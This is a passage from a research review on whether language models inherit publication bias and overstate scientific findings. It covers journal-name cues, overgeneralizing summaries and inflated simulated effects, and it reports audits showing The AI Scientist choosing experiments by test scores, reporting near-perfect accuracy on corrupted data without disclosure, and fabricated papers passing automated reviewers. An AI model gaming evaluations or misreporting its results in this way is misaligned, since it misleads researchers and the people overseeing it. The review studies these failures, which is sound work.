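On average, *Nature* added 1.94 points and MIT added 0.34, so the journal's effect was 5.7 times the university's. That ratio depends on which journals and universities are compared, and few pairs of journals contrast more sharply than these two. The other journal, which Leyva-Vázquez edits, is little known and covers a niche branch of logic, so the models may have been responding to its subject as well as its prestige. The effect might be much smaller with a respected specialist journal in its place.

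The two studies used different sets of models, but both included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest journal effect in the rating study, at 2.94 points, but showed no consistent effect of prestige in AuthorityBench, so the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. In the rating study, the models had little besides the journal to distinguish the candidates, and a paper in *Nature* is reasonable evidence of a strong research record, though weak evidence of creditworthiness. In AuthorityBench, the models could often judge the claim from what they had learned in training.

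The rating study shows that models recognise prestigious journals and use that information when they evaluate a person. AuthorityBench suggests that a journal's prestige has little influence on which claims models accept. Neither study had a model write a finding.

### Claims that a model cannot check

When a model writes up a study that nobody has run, it has no stored result, so the source might matter more than it did in AuthorityBench. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) created a similar situation with fictional people, buildings and events. They gave 13 openly available models two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality, and attributed each table to an invented source. They measured how much the attributions changed the probability of each answer.

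The sources did change the answers. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations. But repeating the less credible source's information could reverse the preference. Schuster and colleagues did not test journals, and giving an individual an academic title had only a weak effect.

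They also asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models' stated preference was in the same direction as their behaviour but significantly stronger, and in 38 it was reversed. A similar gap between stated preference and behaviour could help explain why journal prestige had a large effect on ratings of researchers and almost none on belief in claims.

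Models can be inconsistent in how they use a source's reliability, even when the prompt states it. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports how often models followed a wrong hint from a source described as correct 20, 50 or 90 per cent of the time. A Gemma model followed it in 1.3, 8.8 and 58.6 per cent of cases, and a Claude model in 2.6, 2.1 and 20.3 per cent. Qwen3-32B followed the hint about equally often whether the stated reliability was low or high.

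In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a hinted answer even when the prompt said the source was never right, which should have moved them away. They may have been responding partly to the mention of an answer, whatever its source. A test of journal names therefore needs to compare one journal with another, because a prompt that names no journal differs from one that does in more than prestige.

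A model that ignores a source may have misjudged its reliability, or it may have judged it correctly and not used the information. The Learn2Discern benchmark separates these two failures for news sites, according to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026). Nobody appears to have done the same for scientific journals.

### Training with source labels

If models respond weakly to source names, one reason may be that developers usually remove those names from the training text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) added each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, above its text for the first 90 per cent of training. They left the domains out of the last 10 per cent so that the model would also work without them.

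The labels made training more efficient. With them, a model with 1.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) averaged 56.7 per cent on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7 per cent for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. The ordinary model needed 50 per cent more text to match it. Gao and colleagues did only one training run per experiment, but the labels helped at all four model sizes they tried.

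They then put a suitable web address, sometimes an invented one such as factquizmaster.com, before the test questions. The ordinary model's average barely changed, from 55.7 to 55.8 per cent, while the labelled model's rose from 56.7 to 57.2. The choice of address sometimes made a bigger difference. On a test of common-sense questions with no worked examples, the labelled model scored 60.9 per cent with a trivia site's address and 53.6 per cent with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

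When Gao and colleagues started the prompt with Wikipedia's web address and let the models write freely, both the ordinary and the labelled model produced less toxic text, although the labelled model improved more. A source's name may thus change an ordinary model's tone while its answers stay about as accurate. If journal names work the same way, putting *Nature* at the top of a prompt would affect the prose more than the result.

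Gao and colleagues found the same efficiency gain when they replaced every domain with a random string, so the names themselves contributed nothing to it. They concluded that the main benefit comes from showing the model which documents belong together. A model trained with journal labels could therefore learn what the papers under each label have in common, including large effects and few null results, without knowing that *Nature* is famous. Labelling the training data by source, as Hubinger and colleagues suggested, could make a journal's name a stronger cue for its biases as well as its quality.

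Web domains are too broad for this purpose, since nature.com hosts *Nature* alongside far less selective journals. Studies disagree about which other labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but that quality scores and labels for topic and format did not speed up training. Gao and colleagues had found topic labels as useful as domains, perhaps because their labels were more specific, describing each document in two or three words.

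Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested them on artificial languages and found that they can make a model worse at inferring a document's hidden properties from a short piece of its text. A model that always saw the journal's name in training might learn less about recognising the journal from the paper. Gao and colleagues saw a related problem in a model trained with labels throughout. It averaged only 50.3 per cent when the prompt had no address, well below the ordinary model.

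### Learning which sources to trust

A journal's name could also influence a model during training, if the model learns more from sources that have proved reliable. It would then believe a prestigious journal's claims even when the prompt doesn't name the journal. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested for this kind of learning with a dataset of 4,000 famous people.

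They replaced people's names with random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about those people. The training text also included statements of who each alias stood for, each marked with one of two random tags that acted as sources. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the second never did. For example, if "xyz" was Cleopatra in a statement with the first tag, the answers would describe xyz as a queen.

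In a second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on statements about new aliases, with no questions or answers to show whether the statements were true. The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it was greater in larger models. It disappeared when the tags no longer predicted which statements were correct.

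When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a third tag it had never seen than with the reliable one, which does not fit a simple account of trust. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, although the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined the two stages. They also warn that they used only toy datasets, so the effect may not occur with the text developers normally use.

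If it does occur, it will not necessarily favour the truth. A tag counted as reliable in this experiment because its statements agreed with other text in the training data. Later papers, reviews and news reports often repeat a leading journal's claims, so a model could learn that the journal is reliable even if its findings fail to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that few later citations mention such failures, so the training text would contain plenty of agreement with the original claims.

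### A direct test of the venue line

A limited search found no experiment that changes only the journal's name in a prompt and measures the findings the model then writes. One of the closest tests, in *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026), attributes misleading biographical claims to *Nature*, but it measures whether a model accepts claims already in the prompt.

A direct test would use studies whose results became public after the model's training data ended. Ideally, the researchers would have committed to publishing whatever they found, so that publication did not depend on the results. The prompt would give the question, sample size and methods, and ask for an abstract stating the result and effect size. Only the venue would vary. It could be *Nature*, a respected specialist journal, an obscure journal or an invented one, and some prompts would name no venue. The model would have no internet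 access.

People who could not see the venue would then record whether each abstract reports a positive result, how large the effect is and how confidently the abstract describes it. Comparing venues would show whether the journal's name changes the abstracts, and comparing the abstracts with the real results would show whether the name makes them less accurate. Suppose the real effects average 0.20, while the abstracts average 0.30 for the specialist journal and 0.36 for *Nature*. Naming *Nature* instead of the specialist journal would account for 0.06 of the exaggeration, and the other 0.10 would appear with either journal.

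The number of questions needed depends on the model's baseline rate of reporting positive results. The figures below assume different questions for each venue, a 5 per cent significance threshold and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

| Positive results with the specialist journal | Positive results with *Nature* | Questions per venue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | about 200 |
| 80% | 85% | about 900 |
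| 90% | 95% | about 430 |

The last row may be the most realistic, since about 90 per cent of the published claims in the SCORE sample were positive and a model may start from a similar rate. Using the same questions for every venue would reduce the number of questions needed. If naming *Nature* changed 11 per cent of the results to positive and 1 per cent to negative, about 90 questions would be enough to detect the 10-point rise. Drawing more abstracts for each question would make that question's average more precise, but it would not replace additional questions. Comparing effect sizes would also reveal differences that a count of positive results misses.

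The test should include base models and assistants, which may treat the venue line differently. It should count refusals separately, because a journal's name, like the story prompts given to ChatGPT, might change how often the model answers. A second version could let the model choose the question, because a journal may influence the choice of topic more than the result.

If the model wrote the same findings for *Nature* and the specialist journal, there would be at least three possible explanations. The model might not have learned how their papers differ, it might have learned this and not used it, or the papers might hardly differ. Adding a venue line with a known, large effect on real results would help tell these apart. One candidate is a registered report, a type of article that a journal accepts before anyone knows the outcome. If the model wrote fewer positive results under that label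 but still treated *Nature* and the specialist journal alike, it would clearly be able to use a publication cue. It would then be more likely that the model had not learned how the two journals' papers differ, or that they hardly differ.

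## Do language models overstate or invent findings when they write about science?

One early experiment put journal names in the prompt, but it did not compare them with lesser journals. In December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Gao, Howard and colleagues gave it the titles of 50 recent papers from *Nature Medicine*, *JAMA*, *The New England Journal of Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*, and asked it to write an abstract for each "in the style of" its journal (*Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, 2023). ChatGPT could not open the link included in each prompt, and the papers were newer than its training data, so it had to make up the results.

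Four members of the research team then read a mixture of real and generated abstracts without knowing which were which. They spotted 34 of the 50 generated ones (68 per cent) but also mistook 7 of the 50 real ones (14 per cent) for generated ones. They thought the abstracts they suspected were vague and formulaic.

The invented patient numbers were better than random guesses. On a logarithmic scale, the number of patients in a generated abstract had a correlation of 0.76 with the number in the real abstract. ChatGPT had evidently learned that a study of hypertension enrols many more people than a study of monkeypox.

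Gao and colleagues did not compare the size or direction of the invented effects with the real ones, so their experiment can't show whether ChatGPT exaggerated. It also can't show how naming a journal affected the abstracts. Only 8 of the 50 abstracts used the headings that the named journal requires, which suggests that the name had little influence even on the format. The experiment also collected only one response per title, and its result is dated because it used the first public version of ChatGPT.

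Language models also invented references in early tests. In *ChatGPT as Research Scientist*, Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 20 influential articles on each of 25 topics in psychology. GPT-3.5 invented 36 per cent of the references it presented as real, and GPT-4 invented 5.4 per cent. GPT-4 still produced many fictional references, but it warned the user about 84 per cent of them, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-3.5.

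### Summaries that go further than their sources

When a model is given a published paper to summarise, the result has already been selected for publication, so any overstatement beyond the paper's own must come from the model. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which came from leading journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet*.

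They looked for three ways a summary might broaden a conclusion. It might drop the limits on who was studied, change the past tense to the present ("was associated" to "is associated"), or turn a description into a recommendation. In one case, the original reported that two weekly doses of a diabetes drug, dulaglutide, had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients.

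Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. The models differed greatly, for example on a set of 100 medical abstracts, only 20 of which contained a broad conclusion.

| Model | Plain request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
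| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common in every model here except Claude. Across the whole study, it about doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (95 per cent interval 1.1 to 3.3 times). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might cause them, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature, which makes the output less random, did help. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76 per cent lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

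Human experts were less likely than the models to overgeneralize. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared 100 full medical articles with summaries that specialists had written for other doctors, and these summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the specialists' summaries. The difference might not have been the same if university press officers had written the human summaries.

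These figures measure only wording. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified a broader claim, and a change from "was" to "is" will mislead few readers on its own. The medical abstracts were also unusually restrained. Of the 200 abstracts in the full set, 108 contained a broad conclusion, including 88 of the 100 from general science journals but only 20 of the 100 medical ones. GPT-4 Turbo's plain summaries contained 33 more broad conclusions than the original abstracts, and 30 of those came from the medical half. The model may therefore have been rewriting medical findings in the style of general science. But the pattern could also arise because most general science abstracts already contained a broad conclusion, which left little room for an increase.

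### Headlines about meaningless correlations

Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, tested for a more serious overstatement, presenting a correlation as a cause. They collected 1,000 abstracts about spurious correlations, such as one between psychology degrees and the name Benny. They asked three models, all now old, to write a headline for each abstract, once as a journalist and once as a senior researcher. Human coders marked whether each headline claimed or hinted that one thing caused the other.

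| Model | Causal headlines as journalist | Causal headlines as researcher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 35.4% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.9% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 12.9% |

An earlier study found that 22 per cent of press releases written by people presented correlation as causation. Two of the models did this more often, and Claude did it less often. The comparison is loose because press officers write about plausible research, while some of the models' headlines may have been jokes. In one causal headline, clean air in Hilo drives a craving for avocado toast.

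In another test, the same models read the records of 20 to 100 patients, arranged so that an experimental drug made no difference to recovery, and rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. GPT-4o mini averaged 75 and never answered 0 in 1,000 cases, while Claude averaged 43 and Gemini 34. The scale must explain part of this, because the correct answer was 0 and so every error counted as an overstatement.

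### Experiments with simulated participants

Researchers in psychology and management increasingly have language models answer experimental questions in place of people, which produces effect sizes that can be compared with published ones. The largest such comparison, *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024), used three models to repeat 156 experiments from five leading journals. (It has since appeared in *Nature Computational Science*, according to Tsinghua University.) There were as many simulated participants as there had been real ones. Each saw one version of the scenario and was not told the hypothesis.

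| Main effects | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant originals that the model reproduced | 73% | 81% | 76% |
| Average effect relative to the original | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 2.4 times |
| Original null results that became significant | 68% | 80% | 83% |

The figure in the middle row depends on the unit. Cui and colleagues used Fisher's z, a transformation that stretches high correlations. In plain correlations, GPT-4's average was 0.336 and the human average was 0.246, a ratio of only 1.4. However, the published effects were probably already too large. If the effects in these 156 experiments would shrink as much in replication as those in the SCORE studies did, GPT-4's average is more than three times the true average.

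The last row is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to use a simulation to learn whether an effect exists. Of all the main effects, 73.4 per cent were significant in the human data and 80.6 per cent in GPT-4's. Together with the figure for null results, this implies that GPT-4 gave a significant result for about 85 per cent of the effects that were significant in the human data and 68 per cent of those that were not. A significant result from GPT-4 therefore multiplies the odds that the human study found one by only about 1.25. Some of the original null results may have been real effects that a small sample missed, and Cui and colleagues point out that the models' responses are less noisy than people's. But it's hard to believe that two-thirds of the published null results were real effects that the human studies missed.

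An effect looks large if the groups differ a lot or if people within each group differ little. GPT-4's differences between groups were 147 per cent larger than the human ones, and its standard deviations were 45 per cent smaller. Cui and colleagues conclude that the larger group differences increased its effect sizes more than the smaller standard deviations did.

Models also overestimate effects in studies that journals did not select. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, review this literature and describe a project by Hewitt and colleagues on 70 preregistered survey experiments. The models' estimates correlated strongly with the human effects, at about 0.85, but were again too large. Hullman and colleagues argue that agreement on past studies can never guarantee that a new one will be free of this bias. They favour combining simulated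 answers with a smaller sample of real ones and correcting for the difference.

Language models often exaggerate effects in simulations, but not always. Lehr and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate how strongly English text associates men and women with certain ideas. Three of its four estimates were higher than the published values. The fourth, for the association of women with home and men with work, was less than half the published value.

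### Newer simulations

Work from 2025 and 2026 has found less consistent results. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 12 classic experiments and ran them on ten contemporary models, with four ways of describing the participant. It scores agreement on whether an effect exists separately from agreement on its size, because a simulation can correctly show an effect but exaggerate its size tenfold. Agreement on whether effects exist was limited and inconsistent. The models' answers bunched at two extremes where people's answers had a single peak, and neither using larger models nor combining several reliably helped. All 12 studies had held up in independent replications, so the benchmark can't show how models handle a false published finding.

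*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments from operations management, is more favourable to larger models. The largest Qwen model reproduced seven of the nine results, and one of the smallest failed on six. The paper names training to follow instructions as a key factor, but all 11 models had received such training.

Two small studies did include findings that had failed to replicate with people. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, simulated 14 experiments, nine that had replicated and five that had not, and checked whether the simulated data supported the original claim. Their best model reached an F1 score of 77 per cent. F1 combines the share of target cases a model finds with the share of its flagged cases that are correct. If the target cases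 are the replicable studies, calling all 14 replicable would score 78 per cent. The study also found that low randomness in the model's answers biased the estimated effects.

In *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, Wong and Maier report pilot results for experiments from Many Labs 2, a large replication project in psychology. When they gave each simulated participant a personality and background, the models agreed with the human replications in 55.6 per cent of the studies that had replicated and 14.3 per cent of those that had not. Without these personas, the figures were 16.7 per cent and zero. These percentages may come from as few as six or seven studies each, but they fit Cui and colleagues' finding that models do worst when the correct answer is no effect.

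### Fraud on request

A model can also produce false science when someone asks for it. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of 13 models that Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher acting in a personal capacity, and the physicist Paul Ginsparg posted in January 2026. The requests ranged from innocent questions about publishing a home-made theory of gravity to plans to submit rubbish under a competitor's name. Another language model judged how much each response helped.

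GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when the user asked only once. When the user followed up with replies such as "can you tell me more", every model eventually helped with some of the requests. Claude models were the most resistant, and Grok models and early versions of GPT were the least. The test has not been peer reviewed, and Anthropic's own Claude Code did most of the work of designing and running it, so the ranking needs an independent check. Anthropic later ran a similar test that counted only content someone could use fraudulently. Claude Opus 4.6 produced such content about 1 per cent of the time, and Grok-3 did so more than 30 per cent of the time.

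None of this measures how often models make things up unprompted. When a user asked Grok-4 for a machine-learning paper with invented benchmark results, it supplied one and called it completely fictional. That user knew the data were false, whereas a researcher who asks for a reading list and receives an imaginary article has been misled. Whether a model complies with fraudulent requests doesn't determine whether it invents references at other times. Selection in the training text isn't needed to explain compliance either, because the prompt asks for the false result.

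A request for "the *Nature* paper" on an experiment that nobody has run falls between these cases, because the user may not intend to deceive anyone. An assistant trained to refuse fraud might leave the numbers blank or label them as examples. A study of venue cues would then find fewer exaggerated results because of that training, not because of the journal.

### Weighing the explanations

Models overstate findings more than the literature does. GPT-4 gave an average correlation of 0.336, whereas an accurate predictor of the five journals that Cui and colleagues sampled would have given 0.246. Llama 3.3 put a broad conclusion in 89 of its summaries, whereas an accurate imitator of leading medical journals would have put one in about 20 of 100 abstracts. Selection in the literature may explain some of the overstatement in these cases, but it can't explain all of it.

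There is better evidence that models reproduce particular published findings. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports 41,904 trials based on classic psychology experiments, in which some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. The name apparently led the models to give the textbook result. Naming an experiment resembles conditioning on a famous paper, but the effect shows recall of a known outcome, not a general expectation that experiments succeed. Recall is a poor explanation for the results of Cui and colleagues, however. GPT-4 reproduced 75 per cent of effects published before 2022 and 68 per cent of later ones, a difference that could easily be chance, and it did no better on highly cited papers.

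Peters and Chin-Yee put more weight on training to please raters. People who compare answers may prefer a confident, widely applicable statement to a hedged one, and training would then reward breadth. They note that most of the newer models overgeneralised more than the older ones, and that ChatGPT-4.5, which was still a research preview, overgeneralised less than ChatGPT-4o. The second point is weak evidence, because the preview was a post-trained assistant too. The Claude models are harder to explain this way, because they were also trained on human preferences, but their summaries were not significantly broader than the abstracts. So if this training is the cause, its details matter a great deal. None of these studies compared a base model with the assistant made from it, which would be the obvious test.

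Post-training changes some simulated findings, and does not always make them larger. GPT-4 reproduced 77 per cent of the main effects in studies without race as a variable but only 42 per cent in studies with it, while Claude showed no significant difference between the two. Cui and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave acceptably suppress such effects. There would be no reason to expect this suppression from a model that simply predicted what psychology journals publish.

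Lack of data accounts for much of the invention. The models tested by Lehr and colleagues made up more references as the topics became narrower, until on the narrowest they tended to reply that they had none to offer. When a model has little data on a topic, its answers can be consistent and still wrong. GPT-4's repeated predictions of unconscious attitudes to sexuality in 34 countries had an average correlation of 0.95 with one another but only 0.15 with the real survey data. But lack of data alone should produce errors in both directions, so it doesn't explain why simulated effects are too large on average. It also doesn't explain errors in a summary whose source is in the prompt.

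The remaining explanation is the format. An abstract needs a result, a headline needs a point, and a rating scale needs a number, so a model that has to produce one will supply something. Both of Li and Flanigan's small models, for example, reported successful experiments that nobody had run. Changing the role from journalist to researcher altered the headlines by only a few percentage points, so the form may matter more than the supposed author. Format is also the hardest explanation to separate from selection, because a model learns the form of a published abstract from papers that have already been selected.

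The explanation varies with the task. Missing data and a form to fill are enough to explain invented abstracts and references. Overly broad summaries seem to come more from writing habits and post-training. Simulated experiments show inflated effects because responses vary too little within groups and too much between them, and the cause of the excess variation between groups is unknown. Most of these measurements are of models from 2025 or earlier, and results differ widely between developers, so current models may behave differently.

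Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, proposes a more direct test of whether models inherit optimism from the literature. Researchers would select 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from a public registry, give a model only what was known at the start of each trial, and ask it for the probability of success. Lee expects models to overestimate the chances of success for trials that failed, but reports no results.

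The proposed measures would need to change to detect optimism. One of them is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen successful trial above a randomly chosen failure, which stays the same if the model adds 15 points to every forecast. High forecasts for failed trials don't prove optimism either. If 40 per cent of trials succeed, a forecaster who can't tell successes from failures should give every trial a 40 per cent chance, including those that fail. Comparing the average forecast with the actual success rate would measure optimism. In this example, an average forecast of 55 per cent would mean 15 points of optimism.

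Even that would not identify the cause, because training to please raters could also make a model optimistic. Lee's better idea is to repeat the test in several medical fields and see whether the models err most where the published success rate exceeds the registered one by the most. There is no obvious reason for errors caused by rater training to follow that gap from field to field.

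## Does training or scoring a system on acceptance have the same effect?

A system's output can favor publishable work even when the prompt names no journal. A developer can train a model on accepted papers or reward it for drafts that a reviewer would accept. A user can also generate many drafts and keep the one that a human or automated reviewer scores highest.

If a model learned a venue's papers perfectly through further training, it would produce what an ideal venue cue produces, with each draft's ordinary probability multiplied by the venue's selection function. Reward training can go further. Suppose the reward for a draft $x$ is the logarithm of its chance of acceptance, $\log s_v(x)$. The earlier formula for reward training, with a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the base model, then becomes

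$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, s_v(x)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is the same as conditioning on the venue. Suppose half of the model's ordinary drafts report a positive result, and the venue is three times as likely to accept those drafts as the others. Positive results then make up 75 per cent of the output at $\beta = 1$, 90 per cent at $\beta = 0.5$ and 99 per cent at $\beta = 0.25$. When the penalty is weak ($\beta$ below 1), the system therefore produces a smaller share of null results than the venue publishes. The exact percentages depend on the reward, but any reward that rises with the chance of acceptance shifts the output towards positive results.

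### Keeping the best of many drafts

Choosing the draft with the highest score selects for both merit and the reviewer's error. Let each score be $S = M + E$, where merit $M$ and error $E$ are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how far the winning draft's merit exceeds the average and how far the reviewer overrates it. The last column is for a separate example, in which one draft in 100 has a hidden flaw that earns it a higher score than any sound draft can get.

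| Drafts | Merit of the winner | Overestimate by the reviewer | Chance that a flawed draft wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 5% |
| 20 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 18% |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 63% |

In the first example, more drafts keep producing better work. The overestimate also grows, as in the winner's curse, but it always makes up half of the winning draft's advantage. In the second example, the error eventually decides the outcome, because with enough drafts a flawed one is almost certain to appear (the chance is 95 per cent with 300 drafts). So whether more drafts help depends on how the reviewer's worst mistakes compare with the best genuine work.

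Neither example makes the winning claim more striking. If the reviewer's errors are unrelated to how bold a paper is, they inflate the scores without exaggerating the claims. Scoring on acceptance exaggerates findings only if bold drafts tend to get higher scores than their evidence deserves.

### The AI Scientist

The company Sakana AI and university researchers developed The AI Scientist, a system that uses existing language models to take machine-learning research from the first idea to a finished paper. The original version, from *The AI Scientist* (2024), extends code that people supply, and a later version writes its own. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes both.

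The original version prompts the model to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student" who wants "to publish a paper that will contribute significantly to the field". The model then rates its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility, and the program discards ideas that closely resemble existing papers. None of the ratings measures whether an idea is likely to be right. This selection for novelty happens before any experiment and affects which ideas the system tests. It can't directly determine the results, because the system runs real code and records what happens.

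The newer version selects on results later in the process. It tries many variants of an experiment in parallel, and a language model decides which to develop further based on performance figures, training progress and the quality of the plots. At the end of each of four stages, a model picks the most promising experiment and the program continues from there. The system also repeats some experiments with different random starting points and reports the average, which reduces the effect of luck.

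A separate component, the Automated Reviewer, scores the finished paper. Its prompt describes the paper as a submission to "a prestigious ML venue" and includes the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A model writes five reviews and combines them into one verdict. Yamada and colleagues used these verdicts to compare versions of the system. They built the system from existing models, so the verdicts could influence which version looked best but did not train the models.

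The Automated Reviewer is lenient. On 2025 submissions to ICLR, another leading conference, it accepted 83 per cent of the papers that the conference had accepted and 52 per cent of those it had rejected. A favourable verdict therefore multiplies the odds that the conference accepted a paper by only 1.6. In a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, where two human committees judged the same submissions, one committee accepted 48 per cent of the papers the other had accepted and 17 per cent of those it had rejected, a factor of 2.8. Yamada and colleagues call the Automated Reviewer and the human committees comparable because both have a balanced accuracy of 66 per cent (the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers). For choosing among drafts, however, mistaken acceptances matter most, and the Automated Reviewer accepts rejected papers about three times as often.

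With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three papers by the newer version to an ICLR 2025 workshop that accepted 70 per cent of submissions. One paper, which reported a negative result, scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was looking for interesting failures, and the team had tailored the system's writing prompts to match. Because the workshop favoured negative results, a system aimed at acceptance produced one.

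Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) report in *The AI Scientist-v2* that team members helped select the submissions by reading many generated papers. The team chose the final three for their fit with the topic, correct code and proper formatting. Those criteria do not favour strong results, and a team that picked the most impressive finding might have submitted very different papers.

### Choosing experiments by their test scores

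In machine learning, researchers are supposed to develop a method on training and validation data and use the test data only once, at the end. Someone who compares many methods on the test data and reports the best score will overstate that method's accuracy. Suppose five methods are all truly 70 per cent accurate and each is tested on 1,000 examples. If their errors are independent, the best of the five will score 71.7 per cent on average, and the best of 100 such methods will score 73.6 per cent. Either score would look like an improvement over an existing method that scores 70 per cent.

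Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether automated systems select in this way. They audited the newer AI Scientist and another system, Agent Laboratory, on an invented puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, which could not have been in any model's training data. They took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked in the same order on every measure, and had the system choose one. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and had the system choose again.

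| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist, original scores | AI Scientist, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices both times. The AI Scientist instead chose the candidate with the highest test score almost half the time, even though that candidate's other scores were the worst. Scores seldom conflict this sharply in real experiments, so these figures show what drives the choice but not how much the systems' papers exaggerate.

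In another test, Luo and colleagues flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the labels in the test data, so a sound method could expect at most 80 or 70 per cent accuracy. In four of 20 runs, the AI Scientist reported between 97 and 100 per cent. It had used only part of the data or had generated new data, and the papers did not always disclose this. The system also chose datasets from the easiest of five difficulty levels 47 per cent of the time when the instructions listed the best previous score on each dataset, compared with 18 per cent when they did not.

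Not every fault biased the results towards good news. Luo and colleagues found no sign of either system training on the test data or deliberately reporting whichever measure of success looked better. Agent Laboratory chose its measure largely by which one the instructions mentioned first, and it usually took the first four datasets on the list. These arbitrary habits would add errors in both directions.

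A reviewer who reads only the finished paper is unlikely to notice these faults. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for them, having inserted some by hand. It was right 51 per cent of the time with the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74 per cent when it also had the system's logs and code. A score based on the paper alone therefore gives the system no reason to avoid selective reporting, and may reward the better-looking numbers that result.

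### What automated reviewers reward

Automated reviewers also overlook faults that can be found by reading the paper. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2026) tested whether reviews change when a paper's results, interpretations and claims do not fit together, and found that such flaws had no significant effect. If an author or a program can claim more than the results support without getting a lower score, even a slight preference for important conclusions will favour overstatement.

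In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a program that writes papers without doing any experiments, using only tricks of presentation. Language models reviewed these fabricated papers, using acceptance standards calibrated on real data, and accepted them at rates of up to 18 per cent. That figure comes from the 2026 version of the paper, and the 2025 version gives different ones. The reviewing models often noted integrity problems in a paper but still scored it high enough for acceptance. Attempts to improve detection brought it barely above chance.

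At an 18 per cent acceptance rate, a program that submitted ten fabricated papers would have an 86 per cent chance of at least one acceptance, if the verdicts were independent. Jiang and colleagues set out to deceive the reviewers, so we can infer little from their figure about how often an honest system fabricates. But it does show that acceptance by a language model is weak evidence that an experiment took place.

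*Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* reports the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave to 73,489 articles from 15 health and life-science journals. The word "novel" appeared in 12 per cent of the titles and abstracts in the higher-scoring half and 6 per cent of those in the lower-scoring half. The scoring prompt asked about originality as well as rigour and significance, so a model following it might well give credit to an article described as novel in its title or abstract.

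Among the other words, "no" was associated with lower scores in five journals, as one would expect if the model marked down null findings, but so were "significant" and "statistically". The pattern is therefore not a simple preference for positive results. Many of the low-scoring words are typical of studies of patients and students, which suggests that subject matter explains much of the pattern. The study used articles from one publisher, tested only two medium-sized models, and had no expert scores for comparison. A better test would add or remove the word "novel" in otherwise identical abstracts.

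### Training on what gets published next

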